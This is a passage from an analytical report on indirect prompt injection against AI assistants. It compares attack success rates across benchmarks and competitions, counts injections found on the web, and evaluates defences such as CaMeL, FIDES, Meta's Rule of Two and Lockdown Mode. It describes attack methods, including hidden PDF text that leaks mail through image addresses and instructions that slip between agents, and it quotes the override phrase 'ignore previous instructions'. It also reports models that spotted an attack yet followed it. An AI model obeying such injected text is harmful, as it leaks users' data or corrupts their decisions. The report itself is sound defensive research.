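| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
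| Claude Opus 4.6, programming, safeguards off | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 on the screen task with safeguards on. The safeguards reduced the attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, and they show a real improvement from one model to the next. The fall from 4.7% to 0.2% reflects both better models and a different test. TechFeed reports that Anthropic dropped the older benchmark because Claude models had nearly saturated it.

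Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success a great deal, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 99%. Apparently, some scenarios resisted every attack, while others gave way quickly. A firm would need to know which kind its own assistant resembles, and it can't learn that from an average.

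Other companies' models did worse on the newer benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 16.5% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% and GPT-5.5 20.8%. These figures come from the card of Anthropic, a competitor that ran the tests and had helped design the benchmark. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 offers little to check them against. VentureBeat compared the developers' documents and found that this card gives a single score from an internal test of known attacks on connectors, with no figures for repeated attempts.

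Opus 5 also had a success rate of 0% across 129 scenarios for browser agents, which led The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* to its hopeful title. But 129 is a small number. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true rate *p* could still be as high as the value for which

$$(1-p)^{129}=0.05,$$

or about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. And real attackers don't choose at random. They look for the case that the test left out.

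### Public competitions

Competitions better show what determined people can do, and they record failures as well as successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition where almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 of those attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded.

The organisers then reran a subset of the attacks and counted results by behaviour, meaning a particular violation that an attacker might want. Models committed 20% to 60% of the violations with a single query, and most came close to 100% with ten. The competition's 3% success rate is much lower than the ten-query figure because it counts every attempt, including clumsy early ones, whereas the ten-query figure counts a violation if any of several attacks succeeded.

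Indirect injections did much better than direct ones in this competition. For breaches of confidentiality, the average success rate was 29.8% when the instructions came through outside data and 7.8% when the participant typed them to the model. (These averages must use a different count from the overall 3.4%, since they are all higher.)

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a later competition that dealt only with indirect injection. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

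Claude Opus 4.5 has two single-attempt attack success rates, 0.5% in the competition and 4.7% on the older Gray Swan benchmark. Both may well be correct, because the competition averaged over everything people tried, while the benchmark used attacks that The Decoder describes as very strong. The competition rate is more relevant to an office worried about casual mischief, and the benchmark rate to one that expects a skilled attacker.

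Neither figure reflects how hard it is to deliver an attack, because the organisers had already placed the attacker's text where the agent would read it. Gray Swan also shares the attacks on each model with that model's developer, so a later model's good score on similar attacks could partly reflect familiarity with them.

Gray Swan now holds this competition regularly, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also mentions a three-week public bounty for indirect injections against production agents, which include the software around the model. Results from that bounty would better approximate the success rate of whole attack chains than any of the figures above.

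### AgentDojo and the meaning of zero

Many researchers still use AgentDojo, one of the two simulated environments in Liu's test of detectors. Debenedetti and colleagues released it in 2024 as a public benchmark, with tasks in banking, travel booking, office work and Slack. The version described in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) combines 97 ordinary tasks with 35 malicious ones into 949 attack scenarios. Fixed rules determine whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

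AgentDojo still separates weak models from strong ones. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compares 13 models from six providers on it and finds substantial differences in their behaviour. The benchmark is probably less useful for ranking the best models, because its original attack has become too easy to resist. In *AutoDojo* (2026), that attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. When an input filter cut the original attack's success rate to zero, newly generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

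Developers have responded by replacing fixed attacks with ones that adapt. In the tests for Muse Glimmer, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, acts as the attacker and rewrites a failed injection up to six times, so the score reflects modest persistence.

Even an attack success rate of zero may not mean that a model recognised the attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but the records showed that the model had often put off financial actions because it lacked details. Telling the model that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification removed some of the inaction that had made it look secure.

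Users can also remove that caution by leaving more of a task to the agent. *AutoDojo* groups tasks by how precisely the user specifies them. In the banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action most open and 13.9% when the user specified everything. If Ines asks her assistant to "deal with" the supplier's PDF, she leaves more opportunity for an injected instruction to take effect than if she asks for a three-line summary.

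The benchmark also has a design flaw. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill, so the agent can't finish the job even if it resists the attack. A competent attacker would leave the bill in place, as the supplier left the prices in Ines's quotation.

Another weakness of widely used agent benchmarks is that they cover only some of the ways attackers construct injections, according to a comparison by Damianakis and Psounis. In one competition with an email assistant, participants favoured the kinds of injection that benchmarks include least often.

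### Injections on the public web

Benchmarks can't show how many people are attempting such attacks. For that, researchers have searched archived web pages for injected instructions.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) gives the most detailed count. In the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses mentioned earlier, the researchers searched pages from October 2025 for almost 4,000 typical phrases and checked the matches. They confirmed 15,387 injections, including some found through two other search services. More than half were meant to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce junk. Thousands of others came from site owners who wanted to identify AI programs or keep them away from the site's content.

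Only 13 of the 15,387, or about one in 1,200, were attempts to obtain data. Nine targeted the model's system prompt and four targeted secrets.

The researchers also gave 100 of the injections to 13 models, in four page formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so 4.2% of the time and closed commercial models 0.6%. In six cases, a model pointed out the attack but still followed it. These figures measure only whether the models followed the injected text, since they had no tools that could send data.

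In April 2026 Google published a similar search of Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for phrases common in injections, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, which were cruder than the rest. The example they show seems to be a site owner's experiment. They did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, even though security researchers had published working methods the year before.

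Google also repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The malicious category seems to include attempts to delete files as well as to steal data, so the 32% does not measure the growth of data theft alone. Google expects attacks to increase in number and quality as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate their work.

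A day earlier, the security firm Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes examples from live websites. One contains a request for an API key, another is meant to make an agent send 5,000 dollars, and a third contains instructions for the model to refuse questions about the page and write a poem about corn. The API key request also includes the word "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so it may be part of a puzzle.

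Sewani writes that each case ends in a real-world action, but the article shows only the injected text, not an agent obeying it. He also thinks the same wording on several sites points to organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. In their collection, 54 templates account for 95% of all injections, and most of those have nothing to do with theft. People copy a joke or a notice against AI crawlers from one another without being organised. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the two reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

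The lack of sophisticated attacks may partly reflect the search method. Researchers who look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" will mostly find attackers who write that way. None of these searches would have found Aim's email to Copilot, both because of its wording and because web archives do not contain mailboxes, support tickets or shared calendars. Most of the attack chains in earlier sections began in those places.

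### What disclosures leave out

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has drawn a more alarming conclusion from its own monitoring. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) reports that criminals are already using indirect injection in attacks. Its main example is a page that sells "military glasses" at a fake discount and contains hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. This is good evidence of criminal intent, but the researchers know of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad-review system. They rank attacks by the attacker's goal because they have little information about which attacks succeeded.

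Unit 42's article also advertises Palo Alto Networks' products, and Forcepoint's ends with a notice that its customers are protected. Aim, Radware, Varonis and Noma likewise sell protection against the kinds of attack they disclose. All these companies therefore have a reason to choose dramatic cases and describe them dramatically. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports another Forcepoint experiment. It tested a single summarizer with no safeguards, though the title suggests a general danger to email assistants.

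The reporting firms' commercial motive is a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks work. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Salesforce all fixed flaws that these firms reported, and they would have had little reason to do so if the attacks had failed. But the disclosures can't provide a success rate, because firms rarely publish failed attempts.

The evidence is weakest for harm to real victims. The closest to a documented case is the theft of Cline's publishing token. The attacker probably got in through an issue containing injected instructions, but this has not been confirmed.

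A lack of public cases is less reassuring if thefts are rarely noticed and made public. If each theft had a 1% chance of becoming public, there could be 100 successful thefts and still a 37% probability of no public case, because $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$. If the chance were 50%, even ten thefts would almost certainly produce at least one public case. None of the studies above estimates this chance, but it may well be low for chains such as EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, which left the victim little to notice.

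## Which defences break the chain?

Brandt Pumps can't know how many poisoned PDFs will arrive, but it can limit the damage any of them can do. Most importantly, a defence should still work after the model has started to follow the attacker's text. An input filter can't help then because the text is already in the context, but a mail server can still reject the assistant's search because the rejection doesn't depend on the model.

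| Stage | Defences | Do they still work after the takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and takeover | input filters, marks on untrusted text, training | no |
| Takeover | restricted designs such as CaMeL | yes, if the model that chooses the actions never receives the attacker's text |
| Access | narrower rights, the Rule of Two | yes, for anything the firm has switched off |
| Exit | information-flow control, Lockdown Mode | yes, for the exits they cover |
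| Access and exit | human approval | only if the person notices the attack |

### Can anyone prevent injection altogether?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He advises firms to plan for the risk that remains and to be wary of any product whose maker says it can "stop" injection. If a system can't tolerate that risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

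This is a judgement about current models, not a proof. Some of them, such as Claude Opus 5, have become much more resistant to attack, but many firms use smaller, cheaper models. *CapLite* (2026), a paper on assistants built on small models, tests a simple defence that repeats the user's request in the prompt. Across eight models, 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) still succeeded.

David C therefore relies mainly on deterministic safeguards, ordinary software that limits what a misled model can do and applies the same rule every time. The simplest rule he describes, which came from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, is that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Ines's assistant could read only what the supplier may read while it was reading the supplier's PDF, so there would be nothing to steal. But it also couldn't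 compare the quotation with rival offers, which is much of what a purchasing department wants from an assistant. The other defences are meant to preserve more of the assistant's usefulness.

### Designs that restrict the assistant

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose assistants are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. It proposes six designs for narrower assistants. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

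| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | nothing through those results |
| Plan, then execute | the model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | a separate model call reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | get its own document misclassified |
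| Dual model | a model with tools handles only placeholders, and a model without tools reads the text | change the value behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | the model writes a complete program in advance | change the data that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | the software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | affect earlier steps, if the user pasted the text into the prompt |

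The right defence depends on the assistant's job. A customer-service bot can often manage with an action selector, because it only has to find the right link or settings page. Ines's assistant has to read documents, so it needs a more permissive design. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider planning first, the dual model and writing code in advance.

Planning before reading the PDF would have stopped the original theft, since a plan for summarising a PDF contains no mail search. But it doesn't protect the content of the planned actions. In one published example, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. A poisoned calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the text of the email.

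### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual model with a program written in advance and adds a record of where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
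2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, called the quarantined model. This model has no tools. It returns a value, such as a summary or an address, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planning model.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call on the basis of those tags.

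If Ines asks for a summary of the quotation, the planning model might write this program:

```
quotation = open_attachment("quotation.pdf")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this quotation", quotation)
show_to_user(summary)
```

The white paragraph reaches only the quarantined model, which can't search her mail. The program doesn't include a mail search either, so the rival prices stay in her mailbox. The paragraph can still corrupt the summary. It could even add an image address to the summary, but that address couldn't contain anything from her mail.

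The tags matter when the program has to use something from an untrusted text. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. An attacker who can post in the channel can't add a step to the program, but can get the quarantined model to return their own address instead. The program would then run as written and send the message to the attacker. A policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks this, because the tag shows that the address came from the channel.

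The same policy would block the message even if the address really were Bob's, since his address came from the same channel. The interpreter records where a value came from, but not whether it is correct. Someone at the firm has to decide in advance which sources to trust for which actions, and each strict decision blocks some legitimate work.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*AutoDojo* includes tests of CaMeL with newer models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 50.4% to 0.3% in one set of attacks and from 34.7% to 0.3% in the other. But the agent also completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks, 28.1% compared with 63.2% without a defence.

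CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only change the prompt or filter the input, according to *ToolFence* (2026), though its explanation gives no figure. CaMeL is slower because the planning model has to write a program and rewrite it when it fails, and each untrusted text needs another call to the quarantined model.

A firm can't skip writing policies and rely on the separation alone. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

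Two further attacks succeeded without policies because the user had asked the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, with a command for each available tool. This gave the file's author control of the tools even though the planning model never read the file. Ines's order form, which includes notes on how to complete it, raises the same problem. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems ended up with much the same few unsolved cases, which suggests a limit of the whole approach rather than a weakness of CaMeL.

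### Several protected agents in a row

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without data policies. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent the messages. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

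The database agent and the coordinator ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. But the coordinator put the summary, with the injected instruction in it, into its request to the third agent, and the untrusted label was lost on the way. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its planning model read the instruction and added an email to the attacker. ServiceNow's agents, which had no such protection, had passed on an attacker's request in a similar way.

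Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this gap between agents by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the repaired version. The repair reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly for the strongest models. The figure for ordinary CaMeL may be low partly because the attacks weren't designed to exploit the gap.

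Nikolaou and colleagues also extend CaMeL, with software that checks the whole program before any tool runs. It can therefore enforce rules about the order of actions, such as requiring the incident team's approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the software reports that path to the planning model, which tries again. Because the check simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs, but it rejects unsafe ones before they do anything.

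### Fewer rights for each task

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. It is the oldest of these defences and works even if someone has misled the model. In its guide for companies, OpenAI adds that security teams must check who an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted limits.

The simplest way to apply this to an assistant is to switch off unneeded tools at the start of each task. When Ines asks for a summary of a PDF, the assistant needs to open the attachment but not to search her mail. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. A model chose the necessary tools before the task began, and the number of successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. The method fails when the attacker needs the same tools as the user, for example when Ines asks for a comparison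 with rival offers and the mail search has to stay on.

The firm could still restrict that search to her purchasing folder. This wouldn't protect the three rival prices, but it would keep the IT contractor's access token out of reach, provided his email was filed elsewhere.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule based partly on Willison's lethal trifecta. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

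- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three, the agent should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Willison's third condition covers only communication. Meta's also covers changes the agent makes, so it applies even when an attacker wants to delete files or place an order rather than steal data.

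Ines's assistant has all three properties, and Brandt Pumps could remove any one of them. It could let the assistant open only documents from trusted senders, but the valve supplier may well be one of them. It could use a separate assistant, without access to her mailbox, to summarise the PDFs, but then Ines would have to compare the offers herself. Or it could stop the chat window from loading outside images, which would barely limit what this assistant can do.

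The choice becomes harder as the firm adds tools, because an assistant that handles orders needs to change things. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as an agent that works in the background with nobody available to approve its actions. The rule also depends on what counts as a session. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context, but an assistant with memory can carry an attacker's instructions into the next session, as ChatGPT did in the ZombieAgent attack. A firm applying the rule would have to treat such memory as untrustworthy input.

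### How FIDES labels trust and secrecy

The Rule of Two switches off whole functions. Information-flow control is more selective, because it enforces rules outside the model that limit where data may go based on its origin or secrecy. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives every piece of data two labels, one for trust (T for trusted, U for untrusted) and one for secrecy (L for public, H for secret).

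When the software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind:

$$T\sqcup U=U,\qquad L\sqcup H=H$$

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining labels. For example, a summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is labelled untrusted. The secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers, and then only people on every source's list may read the result. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both.

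Suppose Ines asks the assistant to compare the supplier's quotation with a rival offer in her mail.

| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ines's request | trusted | anyone |
| The supplier's PDF | untrusted | Ines, the supplier |
| The rival offer | untrusted | Ines, the rival |
| The comparison | untrusted | Ines |

This time the task includes a mail search, so the white paragraph and the rival price are in the same model call. The paragraph can make the model put the price in an image address. But the software labels the comparison according to its sources, without examining its wording, so converting the price to Base64 doesn't help the attacker.

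Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. The other lets data leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The image request would violate both, because untrusted text determined the address and the attacker's server is not allowed to read the data.

However, the tested version of FIDES would probably have missed this theft. It treats replies to the user as harmless and checks the policies just before tool calls, while Ines's chat window loads images directly from a reply. The paper notes that developers can also check replies where necessary. Brandt Pumps would have to realise that its chat window needs this check, or turn off outside images after all.

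### Keeping the assistant useful

With labels, reading one untrusted email makes an assistant's whole context untrusted, and the software then blocks most further actions. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted values in variables and gives the planning model only their names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable and read the text, but that makes its context untrusted.

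A developer may decide to let very short answers through. In one example, the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no. An attacker can make it give the wrong answer but can't fit an instruction into that answer. Costa and colleagues add the type of answer to the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email and still refuse free text.

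They then tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
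| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

No attack succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent without policies. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these and rejected them. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so hiding the text in variables was not enough by itself.

The paper emphasises that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under policy checks. However, its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. Some of this loss is intended, since many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Some comes from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables, and a better model helps. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under policy checks grew to 16%. FIDES also needs extra model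 calls, which take time and tokens, but the researchers did not optimise or measure this overhead.

The result of zero successful attacks also depends on labels that a firm would find hard to match. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Nobody at Brandt Pumps has a list of the fields that attackers will use. If Tomas forwards a supplier's email to Ines, a colleague has sent her text written by an outsider, and someone has to write a rule for that. The reader lists are also estimates, because the researchers inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although people may have shared it more widely.

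### Human approval and its fatigue problem

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparing protected agents with unprotected ones in this way. They argue that agents rarely act without supervision. GitHub Copilot, for example, can read files by itself in the code editor Visual Studio Code but asks the user before using other tools. An unprotected agent's high score therefore assumes that a person is available to approve everything it does.

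Approval depends on the person's attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Suppose Ines is asked to approve 40 actions a day for 220 working days a year, and one attack a year reaches her. She would have to catch one bad request among 8,800, and most of the others would look much like it.

Labels can reduce the number of requests, because the software has to ask only when an action breaks a policy. Kolluri and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo. They also built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planning model is given the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. These are their results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

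| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a text before reading it. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but the one approval covers everything in the text. If Ines vouches for the supplier's PDF because it looks like a normal quotation, the software will treat the white paragraph as trusted too.

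In a second benchmark, with simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals here. But the only tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires the agent to read what strangers have written.

Both tests assume that the person always makes the right decision. Prudentia's best result against the ordinary agent was to cut the number of requests by a factor of 2.9. If Ines's 40 requests a day fell by that much, there would still be only one attack among about 3,000 requests. What a request displays may matter as much as how often requests appear. The Lies-in-the-Loop attack worked because the attacker could forge what the request displayed. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the data's origin, which an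 attacker can't alter, but they leave the screen's design to future work.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has taken a simpler approach to the exit stage. On 13 February 2026, it announced Lockdown Mode, a setting that can restrict or fully disable risky features such as web browsing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The setting does less than that headline suggests. OpenAI writes in its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that the setting is meant to reduce the risk of data theft through prompt injection by limiting outgoing network requests. The company does not claim there that the setting keeps injected text out of the context or stops the model from following it.

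Lockdown Mode is still useful after an attacker has taken over the assistant. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* explains that it disables certain tools deterministically, so the model can't turn them back on, however persuasive the attacker's text is. OpenAI had earlier tried to separate safe web addresses from dangerous ones, but Radware found a way around those restrictions.

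The setting is optional because it makes ChatGPT less useful, as OpenAI acknowledges. Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly to research current events would lose much of its value, while a lawyer working through confidential files might hardly notice the difference. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* therefore recommends the setting for users at higher risk. Everyone else gets "Elevated Risk" labels on certain features, which leave the decision to the user and have the same weakness as approval requests.

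Brandt Pumps could do the equivalent by blocking outside images in the chat window. That would close the only route the assistant has today for sending data out, but the firm would have to review the decision whenever it adds a tool, such as one that edits the delivery calendar it shares with suppliers.

### What labels can't track

FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another. Costa and colleagues state that an observer could still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order, and that their model excludes timing and network packet size. Suppose Ines's assistant plans to request a new quotation if the rival's price is lower, and otherwise do nothing. The supplier never sees that price, but learns from the request that it was lower.

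Preventing this as well would mean forbidding almost every outside action after the assistant has read something secret, which the researchers consider too restrictive. Such leaks are usually small, but enough yes-or-no answers can reveal a login code. A developer who makes an exception for short answers should therefore also limit how many can be sent out.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists side channels among three gaps in CaMeL and warns that timing channels can persist even under strict control of the data. Another gap is that CaMeL trusts the user's first request. This would matter for Reprompt and SearchLeak, where the attacker's text came from a link and Copilot treated it as the user's request. CaMeL would have passed such text to its planning model, and only its data policies could then have stopped the theft.

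### Harm that needs no exit

An attacker may not want to steal any data. The white paragraph could make the summary give the wrong payment terms or describe the supplier as the cheapest of four. Ines might then place a bad order herself, using her own access rights, without the assistant making any suspicious tool call.

CaMeL and FIDES do little to stop a PDF's author from influencing its summary, because the quarantined model has to read the PDF to summarise it. Costa and colleagues don't count an attack as successful if it only changes text without redirecting the agent or leaking secrets. Meta's rule also excludes misinformation in a reply, which Meta considers less serious. But a purchasing department could lose more money from a false price than from a leaked one.

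This is a good reason to keep using filters, marks and trained models even though none is reliable. They are the only defences discussed here that lower the chance of a corrupted summary, apart from Ines reading the quotation herself. They also let fewer attacks reach a badly written policy or a tired employee.

Using a classifier to relax the stricter rules is risky. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted after a classifier has passed it. This would restore some of the lost usefulness, but an attacker who deceived the classifier would then also get past the policies, and the researchers warn against weakening the guarantees too far in this way. If the classifier can only block documents, the policies still apply to any attack it misses.
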